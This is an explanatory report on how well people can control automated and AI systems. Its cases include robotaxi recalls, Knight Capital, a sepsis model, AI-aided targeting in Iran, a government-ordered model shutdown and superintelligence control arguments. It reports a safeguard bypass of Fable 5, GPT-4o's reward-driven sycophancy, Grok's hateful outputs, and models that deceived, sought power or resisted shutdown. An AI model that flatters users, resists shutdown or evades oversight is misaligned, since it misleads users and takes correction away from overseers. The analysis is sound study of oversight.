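Waymo owns its cars, so it can change or restrict all of them without asking anyone to visit a garage, and it has done so repeatedly. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a manufacturer's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, describes a software update for cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. After an empty robotaxi encountered a flooded road on 20 April 2026, Waymo changed its operations the same day, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*.

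A longer series of failures on freeways shows the limits of this kind of control. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo's cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

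Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Between 16 and 29 June it updated all 3,871 affected vehicles to recognise construction zones better and slow down when they might be in one. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight further incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that another car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to make it slow down.

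California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesperson points out that the incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrections. Waymo also withdrew its freeway service in every other market, including Phoenix and Miami, where the department has no authority. It recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, and for now the remedy is to keep them off freeways.

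Waymo could quickly take its whole fleet off freeways, but in two attempts it could not make the cars reliably stay out of closed lanes. By contrast, an attentive human driver can steer around the cones on the spot, though no authority can correct the same mistake in thousands of human drivers within two weeks. Waymo's cars also make the same mistakes because they share software, which is how seven of them entered closed lanes on one day.

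A human driver therefore helps most in unusual situations that leave enough time to respond. The crash records suggest that on ordinary city streets, where dangers often develop within seconds, well-tested software on a restricted route can protect people better than an average driver does. This conclusion doesn't extend to freeways, which Waymo's comparison excludes.

People outside the company have much less control. On the same day as the freeway recall, Waymo issued another because its cars did not always stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. It had already corrected the software. As with the school buses, the cars could stop but did not keep following the order, so they lacked the persistence that Li and colleagues require of a controllable agent. A police officer has legal authority over a driverless car, but a hand signal works only if the software interprets it correctly.

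### What regulators can see and do

A company needs a DMV permit to run a driverless service in California, and the department can add restrictions to the permit, as it did in November. Before it lets Waymo back on the freeways, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has set no date for Waymo's return, according to Potter.

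Since 2021, the federal regulator NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and it uses the reports to look for defects and enforce recalls. Since a 2025 amendment, companies no longer have to report many trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Senator Markey wants federal oversight to cover remote assistants as well, partly because some of them work overseas (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). About half of Waymo's remote assistants are in the Philippines.

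Companies do not have to report how many miles they drive. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, but could not calculate a crash rate for either. Waymo supplies its mileage voluntarily, and a company with a worse record would have less reason to do so. The good results are therefore evidence only about Waymo, and outsiders cannot tell whether the other companies' cars are as safe.

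## Case reports from financial markets, hospitals and armed forces

People who oversee trading programs, hospital alerts and targeting software, like drivers who supervise a car, may have too little time to correct the system. Some have enough time but the wrong information. Much of the evidence in these fields comes from investigations of single failures, which can establish how fast the system acted, whether anyone could undo the harm, who had the power to stop the system, and what that person knew at the time.

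### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a software error cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. The broker accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The faulty program followed fixed rules and did not learn, so the case is evidence about speed and permissions rather than machine intelligence.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's router, a program called SMARS, split customers' large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. Power Peg, an old function in the router, originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program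 and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for the router and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, because Knight had no rule requiring a second person to review it. On the eighth server, the setting still activated Power Peg, which now had no means of stopping.

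| Time on 1 August | What happened | What Knight's staff could see |
|---|---|---|
| From 8:01 | Early orders triggered an error described as "Power Peg disabled" | 97 automatic emails before the market opened, of a kind that staff rarely read |
| 9:30 | The market opened, and the eighth server began sending child orders without end | A large position building up in an account for unmatched trades |
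| After 9:30 | Technicians removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg there too | Positions from several sources mixed together in the same account |
| About 10:15 | Knight stopped the orders | Billions of dollars of unwanted positions |

The SEC does not give exact times for the steps between the opening and the end. In those 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced four million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

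Knight's staff could have disconnected the router at any point, but they had no procedure for such an incident and tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Their main monitoring screen was little help because it showed positions without the applicable limits, lagged when trading was heavy, and could not block orders.

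Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when another of its programs traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that program but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the charges over the 2012 failure, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the market access rule.

### Limits, kill switches and trading halts

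That rule requires brokers to have pre-trade limits. Software checks each order just before it leaves the firm and rejects it if it looks erroneous or would put the firm over a set risk limit. Like the braking monitor in a car, the check works without anyone having to diagnose what went wrong upstream.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion. If they grew at an even rate, the account passed its limit in less than a second, and an automatic limit of $100 million for the whole firm would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds. If losses grew in proportion, Knight would have lost about $7 million. The real growth was surely less even, but no human could have stopped the router as quickly as an automatic limit.

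A kill switch cancels all of a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have one. Unless it is automatic, somebody must decide to use it, a decision Knight's staff were slow to make. The switch also leaves the firm holding whatever it has already bought. Exchanges can cancel trades at clearly mistaken prices, but the New York Stock Exchange did this for only six of the 154 stocks Knight's router traded.

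Trading halts apply across the market. In the United States, if a share's price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Halts give people time to think, but they respond to price moves rather than to faults in a program. The SEC linked Knight's orders to price moves of more than 5% in 75 stocks, about half of those affected, so halts would probably have missed many of the erroneous trades.

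In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England warned that firms trading with similar AI models might all act alike in a crisis. It also considered whether a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Both are possibilities rather than reported events. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in 2024, 75% of British financial firms used AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. A pre-trade limit restrains a program that learns as well as a fixed one, but it offers little protection when many firms sell at once, because each can stay within its own limit.

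### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delayed treatment can be fatal. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis. More than half of American hospitals use the model, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. It recalculates the risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the risk is high, but it cannot give drugs itself. Doctors have much more time to respond than Knight's staff had.

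In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. With an alert threshold in the range that Epic recommended, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only about one in eight involved sepsis. Clinicians had already promptly treated all but 183 of the patients it caught, so it added little to what staff noticed themselves.

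Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the study's authors accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but objected to its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. Later research found that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, so a hospital cannot rely on a result from elsewhere, whether good or bad.

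Hospitals can adjust the alert threshold. Lowering it catches more cases but produces more false alarms. Individual clinicians can dismiss any alert they think is wrong, but when the system misses a case, they have no alert to override.

### Locked models and approved changes

Medical regulators have generally preferred locked models, which stay the same until the manufacturer issues a new version. But a locked model can still perform worse if the patients change. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe how the University of Michigan Hospital deactivated its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was producing spurious alerts.

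A model that retrains on recent patients might adapt, but then its original test results no longer apply. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offers a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer lists its planned changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may need a new review.

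For instance, a plan might let a company retrain a sepsis model every six months on a hospital's own records. The company could release the new version only if it caught at least 80% of the cases in a separate test without raising more false alarms than before. Such a plan lets a system change while people control how it changes, although the test is only as reliable as its records and its definition of sepsis. It also helps only with products that the regulator reviews, and hospitals had adopted Epic's model without an FDA review.

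### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

Regulators and hospitals often count on a clinician to catch a model's mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing problems and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

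The researchers also included models with a deliberate bias, such as one that rated pneumonia likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Advice from these models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. On these figures, AI advice improves accuracy overall only if fewer than about one case in five comes with biased advice.

Some clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model, which might have helped them notice the bias. With this explanation, the biased advice still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and the small improvement over advice without an explanation could easily be due to chance. The clinicians were judging written cases in an online survey. In a hospital, they could examine the patient or order another test, but they would also be busier and more often interrupted.

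The sepsis model presents the opposite danger, that staff may start to ignore all its alerts if seven in eight are false. Telling clinicians to be more sceptical could reduce one kind of error and increase the other, unless they have a way to know when the model is likely to be wrong.

### Meaningful human control and the talks in Geneva

The military debate about control has mostly concerned autonomous weapons, which the United Nations describes as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Many governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over them. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended human supervision and limits on the types of target a weapon can engage and on where and for how long it can operate. Commanders can set most of these limits in advance, which matters if the weapon may lose radio contact. American policy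 instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which gives commanders more discretion.

On 18 November 2026, as states met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the ICRC urged them in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control. The convention has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. The conference ended three days later without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as JURIST reports in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

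The conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover software that recommends targets for people to approve. The most serious recent case involves such software.

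### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on software from the American company Palantir. On the first morning of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children.

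The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By June, the United States had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base but had not officially admitted harming civilians. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that accurate guided munitions had hit the site, not weapons whose guidance had failed. If so, the missiles went where they were sent, which means that the people who launched them had control in the engineering sense and the error was in the choice of target.

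The explanations for that choice come mostly from unnamed officials. The New York Times reported that the coordinates came from a military intelligence database that still listed the school as part of the base, although a wall had separated the two for a decade. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), from the partisan outlet Crust News, summarises this account. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) relays Bloomberg's report, but the headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates AI's role by omitting the other factors.

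Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That claim is compatible with much of what the officials told reporters, because software can process an obsolete record as designed and people can still rely too heavily on the result. Nobody has made public whether Maven proposed the school as a target, ranked it, or only passed on an entry from elsewhere, so it is impossible to say how much the system contributed.

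The Pentagon opened its inquiry in March and had not released the findings by 26 November. According to Bloomberg, the report had been nearly complete for months, and advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November. A United Nations fact-finding mission has found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States committed a war crime at Minab. The State Department does not consider the mission's report credible.

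It is also unclear how long anyone spent reviewing the target. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once, and planners may have prepared some of the list beforehand. If 50 reviewers had each worked a 12-hour shift, they would have had 36 minutes per target. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time available for such reviews is "exceedingly small", which makes meaningful human control harder to ensure.

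Other sources could have exposed the error, whereas more time spent rereading the same database entry would not have helped. A Reuters investigation, carried by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school had a website and years of online activity. A Human Rights Watch official told TIME (2026) that changes to the site over the past decade should have given clear signs of a school. An independent check might have given the reviewers more control than extra time looking at Maven's screen.

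### What Article 14 requires

The people in charge lacked different things in each case:

| | Knight's router | Epic's sepsis alerts | Targeting at Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 1,500 trades a second | A new score every 15 minutes | Over 1,000 targets struck across Iran in a day |
| Could anyone undo the harm? | Only a few of the trades | Not if treatment came too late | No |
| Who could stop it? | Knight's staff | The hospital, or a clinician for a single alert | The commanders responsible for the strike |
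| Did they have time? | Before the market opened, but hardly any afterwards | Usually | Not publicly known |
| Did they have the information? | Yes, in emails that nobody acted on | Not from the model when it missed a case | Reportedly not in the database, though other sources had it |

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately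 confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment to the Act, explained in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts.

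Article 14 would probably cover only the hospital case. The Act exempts military systems, and its list of high-risk uses does not include share trading, which has its own rules. The article sets no minimum time for a human decision. A provider can supply a stop button and a warning about automation bias, but the clinicians who saw explanations of biased advice still did worse than those who had no advice.

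### How often control fails

The investigation of Knight revealed a chain of causes that an average could not have shown, from a counting step moved in 2005 to a repair that spread the fault. But it does not provide a failure rate. Knight's router handled at least 1% of American share trading, apparently without a comparable loss on other days. Nobody writes a public report about a router that works or a limit that blocks a bad order, so large, visible failures are heavily overrepresented among case reports.

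The sepsis study, by contrast, counted every hospital stay, including those in which the model was right. A similar count for Maven would have to cover all the strikes, not only the one that killed children. It would also need a comparison with targeting by people alone, who make terrible mistakes too. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, working without any AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries cannot know whether AI makes things better or worse unless they assess the effects of their operations afterwards.

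## Case reports of correcting or withdrawing a released model

Knight's router, Epic's sepsis model and Maven differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much depended on the software and how much on the people running it. Large language models allow a closer comparison because they are all broadly the same kind of network, but some are hosted by their provider and others are open-weight. Withdrawing a model is a bigger step than stopping one running agent, because it affects everyone who uses the model.

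### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

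The order followed a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, whose researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on the morning of Friday 12 June trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official as saying that the Commerce Department sent it. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

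Anthropic took less than five hours after the order to withdraw a model that was available to hundreds of millions of people. The technical work of withdrawing it may have taken much less time, since the company's leaders were also arguing with officials that day.

Anthropic could shut down two models and leave its others running, but it could not single out the users covered by the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access to both models for everyone. An internet address can suggest which country a user is in, but not their nationality. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* says the suspension turned a restriction based on nationality into "a global outage".

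Convincing the government that the model was safe took much longer than switching it off. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

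The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Suppose a provider receives a million programming requests, 100 of them dangerous. A classifier that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will block 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. The correction was also narrow, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards, although nobody had yet found a method that unlocked a wide range of harmful behaviour in Fable 5.

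Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the shutdown was justified. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. The government secured the shutdown only when it used legal power instead of persuasion. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

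### The over-flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened and how the company responded.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several signals, as a recommender's score does. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the new signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the new signal has weight *w*, the totals are 0.8 + 0.3*w* and 0.5 + 0.9*w*, so training favours flattery once *w* exceeds 0.5. OpenAI has not published its real weights. It believes that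 several changes that each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because automated tests looked good, the few users who tried the update liked it, and there was no specific test for sycophancy. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

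OpenAI could reverse the update without fully understanding what had gone wrong, because it still had an earlier version that it considered acceptable. The reversal also removed any improvements from the update, and it did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI had already published guidelines against sycophancy in its models.

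OpenAI acknowledges in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality cannot suit all of the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. So even if the provider had perfect control over the model, some users would want it to behave differently.

### Rewriting Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has a chatbot called Grok that replies to posts on X. Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, as Czopek (2025) reports for PolitiFact. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

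xAI blamed an update made late on 7 July that had unexpectedly brought back some old instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff noticed the problem the next morning, and the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. They looked for the cause by removing parts of the instructions and testing the results. The lines they identified told Grok not to fear offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. In a thread that contained hate speech, these instructions led it to join in.

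An expert quoted in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* thought a change in training was a more likely cause. Both explanations may be partly right, since training affects how a model responds to an instruction. Outsiders cannot easily check, because they would need the same version of the model and its surrounding code to repeat xAI's tests.

When users asked Grok 4, a model xAI released that same week, for its opinion on a controversial subject, it often searched for Musk's posts first. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) found no instruction telling it to do so. Asking whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, produced a more detailed answer with a range of sources. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it looked up what its company or Musk had said.

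xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's own analysis. It also had to deal with a consequence of the earlier episode. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. As Willison (2025) records, xAI later added the words "even when asked".

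These patches took only days, but each dealt with one symptom, and xAI said it was still working on a fix to the underlying model. Musk had already proposed a much larger correction, in which Grok would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then be retrained on the result (Axios, *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale*, 2025). Retraining can change a model more thoroughly than instructions can, but OpenAI's experience shows that it can also introduce new faults.

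*AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites Grok as evidence for the claim in its title. It argues that engineers can only patch local problems by trial and error because they do not understand the causes. Grok 4's successive instructions fit that description fairly well. But xAI disabled the bot on the day the trouble appeared, and OpenAI restored an old model in about a day. The title leaves out this kind of control. A provider can have almost complete power to switch off a hosted model but much less power to make it behave as intended.

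### Why publication cannot be reversed

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could all act quickly because users' requests passed through computers they controlled. A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up that advantage:

1. The developer uploads the parameters to a public site.
2. Other people download them. Each copy is complete and can run without contacting the developer.
3. Some of those people pass on their copies or publish altered versions.
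4. If the developer later finds a fault, it can delete its own upload and publish a corrected model. But it has no full list of the people who hold the old one and no access to their computers, so the old copies keep working until their holders replace them.

A court can order known holders to delete their copies, but it cannot find every copy or enforce its order in every country. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the June order could not have recalled the copies people downloaded in the first three days after its release. Anyone who holds a model's parameters can also train away its safeguards. A hosted model would present the same problems if someone stole its parameters.

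In practice, size limits who can run a copy. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) announces an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI in the "3T-class", meaning roughly three trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, storing these would take 38 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A company or government could afford that, but very few individuals could. Most users of such a model therefore still depend on somebody else to host it, although they may have a choice of hosts.

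### What a developer can do before publication

Because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, precautions before publication matter more. One precaution is to leave time for testing between announcing a model and publishing its parameters. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and scheduled the release of its parameters for 27 July. Until it published them, it could have kept them private if anyone had found a serious fault. When the parameters were released, The Decoder (2026) reported that a British test had found the model's cyber capabilities far behind those of the leading models.

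Another precaution is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, which may work best for dangers that depend on specialised knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and co-authors, tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on data that excluded texts relevant to biological threats. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing knowledge more than ten times as well as models given safeguards after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. Hacking ability is probably harder to remove because it draws on general programming skill, which developers want to keep.

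### Who gains control from open release

Open release gives users some of the control that the provider would otherwise have. A foreign company that had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to it overnight because of a dispute it had no part in. It could have kept operating if it had its own copy of an open-weight model. A government that relies on a model for public services has the same reason to want a copy. Users of an open-weight model can also keep a version they like, whereas OpenAI changed GPT-4o without announcing the update in advance.

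Outsiders can also inspect an open-weight model much more closely than a closed one. They can measure its activations, as in the experiments on internal steering, and repeat a developer's tests on the same version. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* is sceptical of the idea that open models are dangerous while guarded proprietary ones protect people, which it describes as a story that a few leading developers have tried to tell.

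The same independence is available to criminals, however. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5's customers for 30 days to help it detect and stop misuse, but nobody can monitor every private copy of an open-weight model. The two forms of release distribute control as follows:

| Action | Provider of a hosted model | Developer of an open-weight model | Holder of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the model off | For all users | Only on its own service | Only that copy |
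| Correct a fault | For all users, if it can find a remedy | Can publish a new version, which others may ignore | On that copy, with enough skill and computing power |
| Keep an old version in use | Yes | On its own service | Yes, whatever the developer wants |
| Watch for misuse | Across its service | Only on its own service | Only on that copy |

How far a large language model can be controlled therefore depends on who is trying to control it as well as on its architecture. A government that wants to be able to withdraw a dangerous model has reason to prefer one hosted by a company under its jurisdiction. If it is more worried that another government will cut off its access, it has reason to prefer its own copy.

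## Arguments and expert judgement about systems more capable than people

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could withdraw or correct their models quickly, partly because the models did nothing to prevent it. A superintelligence might resist, and might succeed. No such system exists, so experiments cannot directly test whether people could control one. People instead base their arguments on what they think intelligence makes possible, tests of current models, and how companies and governments usually behave.

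### What *Control Inversion* claims

Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) argues that humanity is on course to build superintelligent systems that it could not control. Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI. He says that for meaningful human control, people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency.

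Today's text generators arguably already fail the first of these requirements, since their developers often cannot explain why the systems behave as they do. A system could therefore lack meaningful human control in Aguirre's sense and still have a working off switch.

Aguirre first argues that control is inherently adversarial. The usual reason, given by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, is that a system will generally achieve more of whatever goal it has if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and gains resources. It therefore has a motive to get around anyone who might stop or change it. People would then face an opponent that is faster and more strategic than they are, and Aguirre expects them to lose "regardless of initial constraints".

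The argument that people could not control a more capable system needs a further premise, that they will give the system enough freedom for its abilities to matter. A grandmaster will usually beat a beginner who starts with an extra knight, but nobody can win at chess with only a king. People probably would give a superintelligence that freedom, because one that could do almost nothing would be of little use to whoever paid for it.

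The argument also depends on the system's goals conflicting with human control. Aguirre points to current models that have deceived people, sought power or resisted shutdown. This evidence is mixed, since clearer instructions removed much of the resistance in shutdown tests.

His next argument applies even if alignment works perfectly. He describes a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the company's rate. For every eight-hour day that the staff work, the chief executive experiences less than ten minutes. While the chief executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company, enough for ten ordinary working weeks. In *Import AI 435*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explains that loyal, well-meaning staff would start to make decisions without the chief executive, because otherwise the company would spend most of its time waiting (Clark, 2025). He finds the analogy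 "quite persuasive".

The chief executive in this story could still close the company, and could also leave standing rules. Such rules can work even on a system that acts faster than people do. An automatic limit, for example, could have stopped Knight Capital's router far sooner than its staff did. But somebody has to write the rules in advance. A spending limit of a million dollars is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write a rule that excludes every strategy the executive would reject if they understood it. The analogy therefore gives more reason to expect people to lose understanding and the power to override decisions than to lose the ability to shut a system down in an emergency.

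Aguirre also argues that three things could undermine control even if the technical problem had a solution: developers race each other, businesses save money by delegating decisions, and systems might spread on their own beyond anyone's reach.

Aguirre concedes that people could in theory reach a controlled superintelligence by building formally verified systems with extreme care and expanding their abilities gradually. He thinks this would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities, and he expects the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to be quicker than most people assume. His conclusion applies only to the current path, so it is narrower than Yampolskiy's claim, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones.

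### Benevolent rule as a loss of control

If the chief executive analogy is right, an aligned AI might look after people very well even though they no longer decided anything important. By late 2026 some people in the AI industry saw this as one of the better outcomes, and critics called the view "handoverism". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes someone at a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule over permanently disempowered people. This is not the outcome he prefers, but he is more afraid that everyone might die.

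Nobody knows how common this view is. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, but this is one writer's impression, not a survey. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has denied that he or the company supports it. Williams doubts the denial because of Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

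In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) opposes a handover but thinks every alternative proposed so far, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last. This leaves out the possibility that people could build superintelligence and keep control of it, which Aguirre's critics defend.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

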